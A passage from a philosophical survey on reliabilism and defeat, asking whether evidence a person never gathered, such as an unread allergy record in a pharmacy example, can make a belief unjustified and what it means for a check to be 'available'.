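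This account may cover Clarence too, because Graham and Lyons allow that a process can deliver a conclusion the person doesn't believe. In a visual illusion, vision may deliver the conclusion that two lines differ in length even though the viewer is convinced they don't. Clarence's ability to learn from testimony might likewise deliver the conclusion that the search is off. The account also doesn't need an unexplained "should", since a reliabilist can define a warrant by the reliability of the process.

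On Graham and Lyons's account, failing to make a check that nobody had a reason to make matters only if the person's existing states already support a defeater. They let the process work only on states the person is already in, so having an unopened encyclopedia nearby doesn't give her a warrant for everything written in it. The same is true of an unopened patient record.

Beddor's own first suggestion, in 2015, was that a belief is defeated if and only if the person has a sufficiently good reason to give it up. Victor's testimony gives Clarence such a reason, and Harry and Larry have none. But as Beddor acknowledges, "good reason" is one of the terms reliabilists hoped to explain.

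This account does distinguish a reason to check a belief from a reason to give it up. Suppose the pharmacy requires its staff to open the record every time. The pharmacist then has a reason to look, but the rule is not evidence that this customer has an allergy or that she remembers him wrongly. So on the reasons account, her belief can still be justified if she skips a check she had a reason to make. If she had no reason to check, skipping the check certainly does not defeat her belief.

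### Does ignoring a warning change the process?

Some reliabilists hope to do without a separate account of defeat. They argue that Dina's belief depends on a different process once Steph has spoken to her. At first Dina was just using her eyes, but now she is using them while ignoring testimony that they are misleading her, and people who do that are often wrong. If so, her belief is unjustified because an unreliable process sustains it, and reliabilists don't need ARP.

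But the process can be described in other ways, and we need a reason to choose this one. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and Conee and Feldman pressed it in 1998. Suppose Smith looks out of her window on a sunny Tuesday afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple tree near her house. Her process can be correctly described as perception, vision, vision in good light or vision on a Tuesday afternoon, and these may differ in how often they produce true beliefs. Her belief could therefore count as justified under one description and unjustified under another.

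One response is to use the descriptions that people ordinarily give. Beddor reports an experiment in which Martin Jönsson showed participants clips from *CSI* and *CSI: Miami* and asked how a character had come to believe something. For 12 of the 16 prompts, more than half the participants used the same verb. In a second experiment, some participants rated how reliable the characters' processes were and others rated how justified the characters' beliefs were, and the two ratings were strongly correlated. This suggests that people largely agree on which process matters. But their agreement doesn't support the proposal about Dina, since most people would say that she believes the sculpture is red because she saw it, and would be unlikely to mention the testimony she ignored.

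Other reliabilists choose the description by looking at what caused the belief. Lyons, for example, describes a process by the steps the mind takes to handle information and by psychological factors that affect those steps, such as how the person directs her attention. If Dina ignores Steph, Steph's testimony may have no effect on how Dina keeps her belief, in which case it would not be part of the process.

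Tim Loughrist replies that something can be part of a person's method without causing the belief. In his example, discussed in *Reliabilism and Defeat*, someone judges in dim light that a grey object is grey. The dimness is part of how the person judged, but it doesn't seem to have caused the judgment, which would have been the same in bright light. *Reliabilism and Defeat* answers that the dim light may be a cause after all, since an outcome can have two causes, each sufficient on its own.

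*Reliabilism and Defeat* proposes a different way to explain how an ignored warning can undermine a belief. To judge a belief's reliability, a reliabilist has to decide which other beliefs are similar enough to compare it with, and the paper suggests comparing whole states of mind and how they came about. Una and Bianca are on Mars, where each takes a measurement with a reliable thermometer and believes the result. Bianca then takes a second measurement, which disagrees with the first, and ignores it. Beliefs formed after one measurement with such a thermometer are usually true, but beliefs held while ignoring a second, conflicting measurement are true only about half the time. So Una's belief is justified and Bianca's isn't, whether or not the second measurement had any effect.

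Unfortunately, this also allows ignored evidence to improve a belief. Suppose you think someone's remark was dumb, but only because you dislike them. You then get excellent evidence that it was dumb, and you ignore it. Most beliefs held by people with evidence like that are true, so yours would become justified, although it still depends entirely on your dislike. To prevent this, *Reliabilism and Defeat* requires a belief to be reliable both when we consider only how it came about and when we consider the person's whole state of mind, with a shared explanation for both. This handles the case, but a reliabilist who adopts it gives up on dealing with defeat just by choosing the right description of the process.

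Una's case shows what these proposals imply about a check that nobody had a reason to make. She could have taken a second measurement too, and it might have disagreed with the first. But since she didn't take it, it is not part of her state of mind and she is not ignoring it, so her belief stays justified. The same is true of the pharmacist who has had no warning. Even if we describe her process as "trusting a clear memory without opening the record", such memories are mostly accurate, and the contents of one customer's record barely change that. But if we described the process as "trusting a clear memory when the unread record lists an allergy", it would usually produce false beliefs. To rule out that description, a reliabilist needs an answer to the generality problem.

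According to *Reliabilism and Defeat*, Jan Constantin assumes that learning of a defeater replaces the original basis of a belief. The belief then depends on a process that compares the support for it with the support for the defeater. If Dina makes this comparison badly, that makes her belief unjustified. But the replacement may not always happen. A stubborn person may hear a warning and keep their belief without comparing anything, and these are the people for whom we most need an account of defeat. If a person hasn't learned of a defeater, nothing triggers the replacement, so failing to make a check leaves the belief as it was.

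### Building evidence into reliabilism

The simplest way to combine reliabilism with evidentialism is to require both that a reliable process produce the belief and that the person's total evidence support it. Dina's belief then fails this requirement after Steph's testimony and meets it again after Cora's. But reliabilists who want to avoid epistemic terms must still explain, without using them, what it is to have evidence and what it is for evidence to support a belief. Beddor's 2026 book develops two hybrid views that try to explain both in terms of reliability.

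The first, Reasons Reliabilism, identifies a person's reasons with the inputs to her reliable processes. Dina's visual experience gives her a prima facie reason to believe that the sculpture is red because she has a reliable process that tends to turn such experiences into such beliefs. When she draws conclusions from what she has reason to believe, a conditionally reliable process can give her further reasons. A defeater is then a reason to think that the belief is false or that her reasons for it don't indicate the truth.

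To deal with defeated defeaters, Beddor borrows a procedure from John Pollock. Every reason is "in" at level 0. At each later level, a reason is in unless a reason that was in at the previous level defeats it. A reason is ultimately undefeated if it is in at every level from some point on. In Double Testimony, Cora's remark defeats Steph's, and Steph's defeats Dina's visual experience, so the procedure gives the following results:

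| Dina's reason | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Later levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her visual experience | in | out | in | in |
| Steph's testimony | in | out | out | out |
| Cora's testimony | in | in | in | in |

Dina's experience is back in at level 2 and stays in, so her belief is justified again. Harry's belief is justified too, because using the Unger Predictor would only make him suspend judgment, not believe that there is no tree or that his experience is misleading.

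Beddor considers a harder variant in which Harry would follow the advice of Elijah, who is right about most subjects but thinks that trees don't exist. If Harry thought about Elijah, he would conclude that there is no tree in front of him. If following Elijah is a reliable process overall, Harry now has a reason to think his belief false. Beddor answers that this reason is defeated by Harry's past experience, which supports the view that things that look like trees usually are trees. That seems right for trees, which Harry has seen all his life. It would help less for someone looking through a new kind of instrument for the first time, who has no experience of whether things are as they appear through it. If she were disposed to follow an adviser who was wrong only about what such instruments show, an unused process could still defeat her belief even though she had no good reason to use it.

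Apart from such odd cases, a check matters under Reasons Reliabilism only if the person had a reason to make it. An allergy in an unread record isn't a state of the pharmacist, so it can't be an input to her processes. Her knowledge of the winter prescription and the doctor's habit is a state of hers, and she can draw the conclusion from it, so it gives her a reason to doubt her belief whether or not she has connected the two facts.

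The second hybrid applies to degrees of confidence. A process is reliable if the degrees of confidence it produces tend to be accurate, that is, high for truths and low for falsehoods. Beddor draws on a proof by R. A. Briggs and Richard Pettigrew about *conditionalization*, the rule that your new confidence in a claim should equal your earlier confidence in it on the supposition that your new evidence is true. The proof shows that, given certain assumptions about how to measure accuracy, for any plan for updating confidence that breaks this rule, there is one that follows it and is more accurate whatever the world is like. Dina breaks the rule when she ignores Steph, so her process is less reliable than it could be.

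But reliabilists ordinarily require only that a process be reliable enough, and nobody follows this rule perfectly. Beddor therefore tentatively suggests that a belief or degree of confidence is justified only if the person used the most reliable process available to her. Dina can't do the full calculation, but she could have taken at least some account of what Steph told her.

Surprisingly, this suggestion can make a belief unjustified for lack of a check that nobody had a reason to make. Adding up a column of figures twice is more reliable than adding it once, so anyone who can do it twice and doesn't is not using the most reliable process available. Her belief in the total would be unjustified even if she had no reason to doubt it and a second attempt would have given the same answer. Under ARP, the unused process would count against her belief only if it would have changed her mind.

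*Reliabilism and Defeat* objects to such demands with the case of a teacher who wants to know whether more than 80 per cent of a class of 40 are doing well. The teacher could consider every student but picks ten at random and finds that nine are doing well. In fact, 34 of the 40 are. The teacher's belief that the class is going well seems justified, although considering all 40 would have been more reliable. If the pharmacist's memory is reliable enough, the same reasoning suggests that she can be justified without going over it again. And if a process counts as available whenever she is able to use it, the most reliable one available to her includes opening the record, so such demands would make her belief unjustified even if the record agreed with her memory.

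## When does a check count as available?

Being able to open the record might or might not be enough to make that check available to the pharmacist. Goldman raised this difficulty when he proposed principle (10). He asked whether scientific procedures were available to people in pre-scientific times, but he didn't answer. He limited the account to internal checks and admitted that this was vague. He thought the vagueness did no harm, because our ordinary notion of justification is vague and a correct analysis should be vague in the same way.

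Even if we set aside new evidence, the question about science remains, because people can apply scientific procedures to what they already remember. Imagine a village healer, centuries before anyone ran a clinical trial, who believes that a certain herb cures fever. She remembers forty patients. She gave the herb to twenty of them and fifteen recovered, which impressed her. Fifteen of the other twenty also recovered. She can count well enough to compare the two groups, and if she did, she would stop believing in the herb. But nobody she has met has thought of comparing patients who took a remedy with patients who didn't. If the comparison was available to her, ARP implies that her belief is defeated. If it wasn't, she may have believed as well as anyone could at the time.

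### What the word can mean

Calling a check available to someone might mean at least six things: she is able to make it, she knows there is something to consult, she could think of it at the time, she has time for it before she must act, she can bear the burden of making it, or she has permission. When the allergy is on a record one click away, the check is available to the pharmacist in all six senses. Each row of this table changes the case so that one of these conditions fails.

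| Where the information is | Why the check might not count as available |
|---|---|
| At another hospital, whose computers are down | She is unable to make it |
| In the memory of the colleague beside her, and nowhere else | She doesn't know there is anything to ask about |
| One click away, on a page that she learned about in training and has forgotten | She couldn't think of it now |
| In another building ten minutes' walk away, when the customer's bus leaves in five | She has no time before she must act |
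| In the same building, when the customer can wait but she would have to close the pharmacy on a queue of patients | She can't bear the cost |
| At another hospital, on a system she could enter only with a doctor's password | She has no permission |

If "available" means only that she was able to make the check, it was available in every row but the top one. An employer deciding whether to discipline her would probably want to know about all six rows.

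The pharmacist knows that her colleague is there and that she could ask him whether he has heard anything about this customer, but she doesn't know that he has. Requiring that knowledge would rule out almost every check, since people mostly check because they don't know what they will find. A more sensible requirement is that she has some reason to think the information might be there. She has such a reason for a patient's record, but not for every colleague in the room.

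Lack of time or permission affects what people may do more than what they may believe. The pharmacist has to decide before the bus leaves whether to hand over the drug, but she doesn't have to make up her mind about the allergy by then. She can suspend judgment and still decide that he is better off with the drug than without it. Similarly, if a judge tells a juror to disregard a confession she has heard in court, she must not rely on it when she votes. But she would hardly be justified in believing that the defendant was innocent, as though she had never heard him confess.

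All the checks in the table are external, so Goldman would exclude them all. But limiting the account to internal checks would still leave us to choose among most of these senses of "available", because an internal check can also be available in one sense but not in another. Suppose the pharmacist would remember the winter prescription if somebody mentioned the doctor's name, but nobody does. She has the memory and is able to draw the conclusion, but she can't recall the prescription now. Or suppose she could work out that the customer has an allergy only by going over every prescription she remembers filling for him, which would take all afternoon.

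### Availability as ability

Beddor suggests the simplest reading, that a process is available to a person if she is able to use it. Following Goldman, he counts only processes that work on states she is already in. Those states include the pharmacist's memory of the winter prescription but nothing in an unread record.

Beddor concedes that this moves the question to what abilities are, though he points out that philosophers have written a great deal about them. Whether a check counts as available can depend on which account of ability we choose. Someone who doesn't know the combination of a safe is able to turn the dial to the right numbers, but in another sense is unable to open the safe. Similarly, the healer is able to carry out every step of the comparison but has no idea that these are the steps to take. The comparison was available to her if ability requires only that she could carry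 out the steps, but not if she must also have the method.

The stricter requirement seems fairer to the healer, and it doesn't excuse the pharmacist. She uses the method of putting remembered facts together every day, and she failed to use it here. But this is a judgment about which abilities should count, and the meaning of "ability" doesn't settle it.

It is also unclear what a person's current states include. Suppose the record is already open in a corner of the pharmacist's screen. Light from the words "penicillin allergy" is reaching her eyes, but she is looking at something else and doesn't notice them. It could be said either that the information has reached her and she has failed to process it, or that she hasn't received it yet.

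### Being in a position to know

An account that starts with facts rather than processes deals with the open record more easily. Simion argues in *Resistance to Evidence* (2024) that people have an obligation to take up easily available evidence, and that a mind that doesn't is malfunctioning, much as lungs are if they fail to take up oxygen from the air around them.

For Simion, evidence consists of facts, whether about the person's own mind or about the world. A fact *e* is evidence for her that *p* is true if and only if she is in a position to know *e*, and *e* makes *p* more probable on her total evidence:

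> P(*p* given *e*) > P(*p*)

Defeaters do the reverse. If *e* is her evidence for *p*, then another fact *d* is a defeater if and only if she is in a position to know *d* and it lowers that probability:

> P(*p* given *e* and *d*) < P(*p* given *e*)

Suppose the pharmacist's memory makes it 97 per cent probable that the customer has no allergy, and the warning in the corner of the screen would lower this to 5 per cent. If she is in a position to know what the warning says, it is a defeater for her belief even though she hasn't read it.

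According to Simion, someone is in a position to know a fact if she has a capacity for producing knowledge that could easily take up the fact in people of her type. Some facts are too hard for the person to process. An adult can infer from a car in the drive that its owner is at home, but Simion's three-year-old son can't. There may also be too many facts to take in at once, as there are in anyone's field of vision. The fact's location also matters. We are supposed to read the newspaper on the table but not a letter under the doormat, because we can't read everything and a newspaper is a more likely place to find written testimony.

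Simion distinguishes being in a position to know something from being in a position to *come* to know it. A person who would first have to open her eyes, turn around, go to another room or telephone someone is only in a position to come to know. That covers the record in another building and presumably also the record one click away, since clicking is as much a further step as turning around. Yet people generally have to pick up a newspaper and open it before they can read it, which is more trouble than a click. The examples therefore leave it uncertain whether the pharmacist in the basic case is in a position to know or only to come to know. Simion allows that being in a position to come to know something may sometimes create obligations too, so the answer may not matter much.

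This account has an advantage over one based on what the individual can do, because it refers to people of her type. A sexist may be unable to believe what women tell him, but people with the same kind of mind can, so Simion counts women's testimony as available to him. The same reasoning makes Victor's testimony available to Clarence, however much Clarence hates him.

This view faces what Simion calls a mild generality problem, because we have to decide which features make up a person's type. She includes stable ones, such as the structure of the mind and inherent physical and social limitations, and leaves out biases, wishes and previously held beliefs. This distinction is hard to apply to the healer. She has the same kind of brain as a modern statistician, which suggests that the comparison was available to her. But she lived in a society where nobody could have taught her to make it,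 and that looks like an inherent social limitation.

In *Resistance to Evidence and the Duty to Believe*, Simion considers a similar case. Ben lives on a secluded island where people have taught him that astrology is an excellent way to form beliefs, and he has no access to any clue that it isn't. Simion concludes that no evidence against astrology is available to him. That seems right, but the healer's case differs because she had forty clues and no way of using them.

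The limit on how much a person can take in helps answer an objection from Timothy Williamson. Suppose the pharmacist could recall any one of the customer's last fifty prescriptions but could not keep all fifty in mind at once, and only the whole series suggests an allergy. If her evidence included everything she was in a position to know, it would strongly support a conclusion she had no way of reaching. Simion answers that her evidence includes only the most easily available set of facts that she could take in together.

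Williamson also worried that too many facts might be equally easy to take in, as simple truths of arithmetic perhaps are. Simion replies that other norms will then determine which of them the person ought to attend to. In such cases we can't tell what evidence is available to someone until we decide what she should be thinking about.

### The available evidence thesis

Many philosophers accept the *available evidence thesis*, according to which the justification of a belief depends on the evidence available to the person, whether or not she has gathered it. The thesis is a compromise between counting all the evidence there is, which nobody could gather, and counting only the evidence a person has, which would let her protect her beliefs by not looking for more. It plausibly implies that a children's doctor is unjustified in believing in a discredited treatment if he still believes in it because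 he has never opened the journals on his shelf.

Michael Zimmerman describes available evidence as evidence that a person in some sense can use and in some sense ought to use. He admits that he cannot say exactly what those senses are.

An example from the history of science shows how hard it is to say when someone can make a check. Biologists long believed that all life on earth depended on photosynthesis. The evidence against this was at hot springs on the Pacific floor, and nobody saw it until the 1970s, when a submersible made it possible to reach them. If the evidence was unavailable until then, it seems that people can keep evidence unavailable just by not building the means to reach it.

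In the 1960s, radio engineers at Bell Labs had an antenna that picked up a faint noise they couldn't get rid of, and they blamed it on things like bird droppings. The noise was evidence for the Big Bang, but they couldn't recognise it as evidence until they learned of a theory that predicted it.

A person may be justified in a belief without gathering evidence that is plainly available. Suppose an archaeologist concludes from old texts and satellite images that there was a Roman camp in a certain valley in Greece. She knows that an aerial laser survey might prove her wrong, but she spends the money on other sites. Her belief doesn't seem unjustified. If people lost their justification whenever they didn't gather available evidence, they could improve one belief only by putting the justification of others at risk, because time and money spent on one question can't be spent on another.

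A defender of the thesis may reply that a survey is not available if it costs too much. But the archaeologist could pay for it. It is too expensive only compared with what she could learn by spending the money elsewhere. So we would have to compare the value of all her possible enquiries before we could tell what evidence was available for any one of them.

This reply doesn't help when the check takes almost no effort. Simion imagines asking a flatmate who is in the kitchen whether there is any milk left, and he says there is. Getting up to look would be more reliable than taking his word for it, but you are not negligent if you stay where you are. She uses the case against Ernest Sosa's suggestion that people are negligent if they could assess their own competence by more reliable means and don't. The case counts equally against the idea that a person must make every easy check to be justified.

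### When thinking produces new evidence

Goldman's restriction to recalling and reasoning would exclude the submersible, the laser survey and the trip to the kitchen. But it works only if we can distinguish thinking about old evidence from gathering new evidence. McWilliams (2023), in *Evidentialism and Epistemic Duties to Inquire*, argues that the two are sometimes the same.

McWilliams is arguing against evidentialists who think that our only duty as believers is to believe well, which means proportioning our beliefs to our evidence and basing them on it. In their view, any duty to inquire is of some other kind, such as a moral duty. She points out that evidence is often complex, meaning that it takes mental work to find out what it supports. In those cases nobody can believe well without reflecting, and some reflection is a way of gathering more evidence. So the duty to believe well already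 includes a duty to inquire.

Evidentialists can resist the claim that reflection can be inquiry by adopting a suitable view of what it takes to possess evidence. Stapleford (2012), in *Epistemic Duties and Failure to Understand One's Evidence*, defends an inclusive view, which counts more evidence as already possessed and so leaves less for reflection to add. But a very inclusive view can make a belief unjustified because of something the person could recall only after hours of effort. McWilliams examines the views of Richard Feldman, Kevin McCain and Stapleford, and argues that each must either accept that reflection can be inquiry or end up with an implausible theory of justification.

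An internal check uses only information the pharmacist already has, but it can still produce new evidence. Suppose she tries to recall whether she has ever given this customer penicillin. She goes back over ten years of visits and remembers several other antibiotics, but no penicillin. Her searching and finding none is some evidence that he can't take it, and that evidence didn't exist until she searched.

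If Goldman excludes all gathering of new evidence, he has to exclude this search too, so failing to search her memory can't count against her belief. If he includes the search, he needs another reason to exclude the click. His best option is probably to rely on his view that justification depends on how well people handle the information that has reached them, which covers the search but not the click. This response is compatible with McWilliams's argument.

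Even this distinction is hard to apply in some cases. If the pharmacist writes down the prescriptions she remembers to see whether there is a pattern, she is reading something outside her head. But it would be strange to treat that differently from looking for the pattern in her mind, since everything on the paper came from her memory.

### How much can vagueness excuse?

A word is vague if it has borderline cases, where it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. Beddor uses the vague words "tall" and "expensive" to explain why Goldman didn't say exactly how reliable a process must be. The same defence works for "available" where the difference is one of degree. The pharmacist might take a second to remember the winter prescription, or a minute, or half an hour. There is no exact point at which the memory stops being available, so an analysis that gave one would misrepresent the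 ordinary notion.

The word "available" is ambiguous in the case of the forgotten page. The pharmacist could clearly have opened the page, but she clearly couldn't think of it at the time, so the case isn't borderline in either sense. Whether the check was available depends on which sense we mean. Goldman's reply doesn't settle this because it addresses only vagueness, and tolerating some imprecision in either sense wouldn't tell us which to use.

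Goldman deliberately left another ambiguity in his theory. He said that reliable processes have a "tendency" to produce true beliefs, which could refer to how often they actually do so or to how often they would in other possible situations. He had a good reason for not choosing, because we normally assume that these two frequencies are roughly the same, so we have never had to distinguish them in our ordinary notion of justification. This reason doesn't extend to "available", since even in an ordinary pharmacy a check can be available in one sense but not in another.

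Goldman's later work suggests that his question about science is also ambiguous. He returned to it in 1988 in *Strong and Weak Justification*, the paper that introduced Ben. According to UC Davis lecture notes on the theory of knowledge, he describes a member of a pre-scientific culture who makes a prediction by a method the culture approves, such as astrology. We are inclined to call this person's belief justified, but also inclined to call it unjustified. Goldman uses the example to argue that there is no single conception of justification. If he is right, the people in his original question were justified in one sense and unjustified in another, rather than near a blurred boundary.

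One could fairly answer that if the ordinary notion is ambiguous, an accurate analysis should be ambiguous too. Goldman said he aimed to explain our ordinary standards, not to improve on them. But this ambiguity makes the theory much less useful in a dispute. Two people who disagreed about the healer would first have to find out whether they meant the same thing by "justified".

Standards that vary with a person's role are a separate problem. Simion compares a doctor who has missed a recent finding with a patient who believes what the doctor told him. She holds that the finding undermines the doctor's belief but not the patient's, because a person's social role helps to determine their type and therefore what is available to them. Similarly, a customer's record might be available to the pharmacist but not to a neighbour standing at the same screen. Neither verdict has to be vague. "Expensive"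 also varies in this way, since a price that is high for a student may be low for a hospital. So Goldman could say that availability is relative to a role, but he would have to add this to (10), which doesn't mention roles.

Availability seems less likely to depend on what is at stake. The record is one click away whether a colleague is merely curious or the customer is about to take the drug. The stakes don't affect whether the pharmacist can click or knows what the click would show, though they affect how much trouble she should be willing to take.

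In *On the epistemic significance of practical reasons to inquire*, Goldberg uses practical reasons for actions such as double-checking an answer to question the case for *pragmatic encroachment*, the view that practical stakes can affect whether someone knows something or is justified in believing it. If his doubts are right, the danger to the customer may give the pharmacist a strong reason to open the record without making her belief any less justified. Someone who calls the record "available" because of the danger is using the word to mean that she should look rather than that she can.

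## Can evidence that a person never gathered make a belief unjustified?

Suppose two pharmacists each give the same customer penicillin because they clearly remember him saying he isn't allergic to it. Neither checks his record, where a hospital added a penicillin allergy last week. One pharmacist has heard from a colleague that she keeps mixing this customer up with his brother, but nobody has given the other any reason for doubt.

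The warned pharmacist's belief is unjustified on almost any theory, because the warning is evidence she already has. Only the unwarned pharmacist's case tests whether evidence a person never gathered can make a belief unjustified. Some of the best-known examples in this debate are more like the warned pharmacist's case.

### The shipowner and the physicist

W. K. Clifford's essay *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) begins with a shipowner who is about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. He knows that the ship is old, was poorly built and has often needed repairs, and people have suggested that it may not be seaworthy. An overhaul would be expensive. He reminds himself that the ship has survived many voyages, trusts in Providence and talks himself into a sincere belief that it is safe. It sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him guilty of the passengers' deaths because he had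 no right, on the evidence he had, to believe the ship was safe. He adds that the man would have been just as guilty if it had arrived safely.

The shipowner did skip an external check, but Clifford's complaint is about the evidence he already had, and an evidentialist can agree with it. To make his case like the unwarned pharmacist's, we would have to remove his doubts. Suppose the shipowner had bought the ship new from a respected yard, an inspector had passed it last month, and a crack had opened in the hull since. It is much harder to say that he had no right to think the ship safe just because he didn't order a second inspection.

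Kornblith's physicist, who is too eager for praise to hear a senior colleague's devastating objection to his theory, is a better test, because on one reading the objection never reaches him. Kornblith judges the physicist's belief unjustified, and Simion's *Naturalised Epistemic Oughts* sets out the reasoning. A responsible believer wants true beliefs, and this desire guides how she gathers evidence as well as how she reasons from it. According to Kornblith, whether a belief is justified depends on whether it results from what such a person might have done. Someone who wanted the truth about the theory would have listened to the objection. Kornblith adds that everyone has a reason to care about the truth, and so about this standard, because true beliefs will usually help people get whatever they want.

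Goldman apparently came to agree about the physicist, despite having excluded new evidence earlier. Simion agrees too, but doubts that responsibility explains the verdict. People are normally responsible for doing something bad only if they knew, or should have known, that it was bad. Kornblith would then be using responsibility to explain what the physicist should have believed, when responsibility itself depends on what the physicist should have known. Simion also points out that even an excellent, open-minded physicist might fail to listen just once. That lapse would damage her belief as much as it damages his, although responsible but fallible people sometimes lapse in this way.

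Kornblith's standard gives no clear answer about the unwarned pharmacist because it leaves open how much checking a responsible person does. A person who wanted the truth about this customer might well click to check, since it takes almost no effort. But the pharmacist has many clear memories that she could check just as easily, and if she checked them all, she would have no time to serve customers.

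### What other people are entitled to expect

Goldberg thinks the answer depends on what other people are entitled to expect of the believer. We expect pharmacists to know the side effects of drugs and lawyers to know the law. Matheson retells one of Goldberg's domestic cases in *Evidentialism & Normative Expectations*. Jackie and Jill, who are married, keep a shopping list on the refrigerator door, and each expects the other to read it before going to the market. Jackie goes without looking and buys only apples, the one item that was on the list three days ago, but they also needed milk. Jill thinks Jackie had no right to believe they needed only apples.

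Goldberg argues that Jill is criticizing the belief, and not just Jackie's behaviour. He defines normative defeat, the way in which he thinks the belief loses its justification, by conditions that come to this:

- The person bases her belief on evidence E, which supports it.
- Other people are entitled to expect something of her as a believer that is related to this belief.
- If she had met that expectation, she would have had further evidence, E\*, which she does not have.
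- E and E\* together do not support the belief.

The unwarned pharmacist meets all these conditions. Her memory supports her belief, her customers are entitled to expect her to consult the record before she gives them a drug, and the record would have outweighed her memory. So on Goldberg's view, her belief is unjustified. But suppose the customer's neighbour was standing beside him last year and remembers his answer equally well. Nobody expects the neighbour to consult medical records, so the neighbour's belief is still justified.

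Goldberg thinks a belief can meet the basic standards of reliability and coherence and still be unjustified because the believer did not do what other people expect of someone in her role. In *Evidence You Should Have Had and Resistance*, Simion explains Goldberg's comparison with a job interview. An applicant may meet every criterion in the advertisement and still lose the job by wearing unsuitable clothes, because some general expectations are unwritten.

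According to Madison's *On Social Defeat*, Goldberg holds that a person is entitled to an expectation if she takes part in a legitimate practice and nobody could question the expectation without questioning the practice or its standards. If a town collects rubbish on Wednesdays, a resident who puts her bins out on Tuesday evening is entitled to expect somebody to empty them the next day. Goldberg concludes that a person sometimes should have known something she was in no position to know. For example, a day-care worker should know where the children are, even after one of them has wandered off and the worker has no way of finding out where.

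Jennifer Lackey, whom Goldberg credits with introducing the idea of a normative defeater, uses the term in a different sense. She defines it as a doubt or belief that a person ought to have and that indicates that her belief is false or unreliably formed or sustained. In Graham and Lyons's fuller version, the person must already have evidence that justifies the belief she ought to have. In Lackey's example, a generally reliable optometrist mistakenly tells Alice that her eyesight is almost completely unreliable. Alice dismisses this for no good reason, and on her way out she sees a car accident and believes that it happened. She has a normative defeater because she ought to believe that her eyesight is unreliable. The warned pharmacist has one too, since she ought to believe that her memory of this customer is unreliable. But the unwarned pharmacist has none in this sense, because nothing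 she has learned gives her any reason for doubt.

Graham and Lyons agree that Alice's belief is unjustified, but they deny that normative defeaters in Lackey's sense exist. In their view, the optometrist's report defeats her belief directly, without any appeal to a belief she ought to have formed. In their example, Edwina phones David from outdoors to say that it is raining, and then Fiona phones to say that it isn't. David has no reason to trust one more than the other. Fiona's call defeats his belief that it is raining, but he ought to suspend judgment rather than believe that it is dry. Since Lackey's shorter definition mentions doubts as well as beliefs, she could perhaps answer that David ought to doubt that it is raining. Either way, the dispute is about how evidence that people already have defeats their beliefs. Graham and Lyons's account also excludes Goldberg's kind of defeat, because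 it covers only the states a person is already in.

### Does the case survive without a warning?

Jackie's belief may be unjustified because of evidence she already has, rather than evidence she never gathered. She knows that a shopping list often changes in three days and that Jill expects her to look. An evidentialist can therefore say that her evidence only weakly supports her belief that they need nothing but apples. Matheson, who defends evidentialism, thinks this reply works in many cases but not all.

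He takes the harder case from Goldberg. Minh, a lawyer, thoroughly researched an area of law a year ago. He knows that this area rarely changes, and a colleague he trusts has mistakenly assured him that it hasn't changed since. As a lawyer, Minh has a responsibility to check for new developments even when his evidence suggests that there are none. He is in much the same position as the unwarned pharmacist, whose clear memory gives her good reason to think that the record would match it.

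Matheson allows that people may be less inclined to find a flaw in Minh's belief than in Jackie's. That difference helps the evidentialist. If ungathered evidence were enough to make a belief unjustified, our judgment that the belief is flawed should stay about as strong without the warning signs, so long as the person still has a duty to look. If the judgment weakens, the warning signs were probably responsible for much of it.

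Goldberg has another argument that beliefs, and not just believers, can be at fault. Janet belongs to a club where nearly all the members are white and nearly all the staff are Black. She sees Roger, a well-dressed Black man, assumes that he works there and asks him to fetch her jacket, but he is a member. If her belief has no epistemic flaw, we can criticize it only by saying that beliefs can themselves wrong people, or that moral considerations affect whether a belief is justified. Goldberg considers this a disadvantage for philosophers who reject both ideas. But they could reply that Janet responded poorly to evidence she already had, because she treated a statistic about the club as good enough evidence about one man when she might have seen from his clothes that he didn't work there.

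### Is gathering evidence an epistemic duty?

Feldman and Conee point out that everyone has some justified beliefs, although almost nobody is fully engaged in a rational pursuit of the truth. They also use a case from John Heil to distinguish evidence from practical reasons. Sally has fairly good evidence that her husband is seeing another woman. She would be better off staying married, but if she believed he was having an affair, she would act in ways that ended the marriage. She therefore has a practical reason not to believe it, but the belief would still be justified. Likewise, the practical reasons for opening the record need not affect the unwarned pharmacist's justification.

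By 2000, Feldman was saying outright that whether to gather more evidence is a moral or prudential question, not an epistemic one. Flores and Woodard (2023) report in *Epistemic norms on evidence-gathering* that others agree. Thomas Kelly holds that a person's reasons to run an experiment depend on her goals, but what she should believe once the results are in does not. Stewart Cohen says that requiring people to seek further evidence, apart from any practical reason, confuses rationality with curiosity.

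On the other side, Hall and Johnson argued in 1998 that we have an epistemic duty to seek more evidence, which derives from a more basic duty to believe truths. This duty would apply to the unwarned pharmacist, since checking the record would correct her belief. But it would also apply to anyone with a belief, however trivial, that more evidence might correct. Flores and Woodard find claims of this kind implausibly strong, and they defend an epistemic duty without assuming that we have a duty to believe truths.

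They argue that there is no deep difference between responding to evidence and gathering it. People can't always tell what evidence they have, since they are often wrong about their own feelings and how confident they are, and they often know that they could consult a second source. Responding to evidence can also take more effort than gathering it, as when someone has to draw the right conclusion from a mass of information rather than look something up. An evidentialist might reply that the difference lies in what makes a belief likely from the person's point of view, not in access or effort. The pharmacist's memory already makes it likely, from her point of view, that the customer has no allergy, while a record she hasn't read does not yet make anything likely or unlikely from that point of view.

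Flores and Woodard's main argument starts from how we criticize people. Suppose Gabe tells you that there are 10 per cent fewer jobs in finance than last year, and you then learn that he got this from an old copy of *The Economist* in his therapist's office, which he assumed was current. You will trust him less, even if the claim turns out to be true. They take this loss of trust as a sign of epistemic criticism. Moral criticism can occur without epistemic criticism. You may blame somebody for lying to you without thinking that he is bad at forming beliefs, and a gossip may deserve moral criticism for prying but be an excellent source on other people's lives. Since we reasonably criticize people epistemically for how they gather evidence, they are probably breaking an epistemic norm.

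One possible objection is that this argument also implies an epistemic norm about eating breakfast. Suppose Hank skips breakfast and does a set of complicated measurements while tired and hungry. People who do that are less reliable. Flores and Woodard answer that we criticize Hank for failing to double-check, not for skipping breakfast, since we would have no complaint if he had asked a co-worker to go over his figures.

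This is a good reason to think that the unwarned pharmacist's omission can be an epistemic fault. If we learned that she never opens records, we would trust her less about allergies, as well as thinking her a careless employee. But it doesn't follow that her belief is unjustified. Flores and Woodard allow that Gabe may be justified on the evidence he has. They think believers have to gather evidence well and also respond to it well, and a person can respond well to evidence that was gathered badly. Evidentialists about justification can accept all of this, provided they give up the further claim that there are no other epistemic norms.

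### Problems for normative defeat

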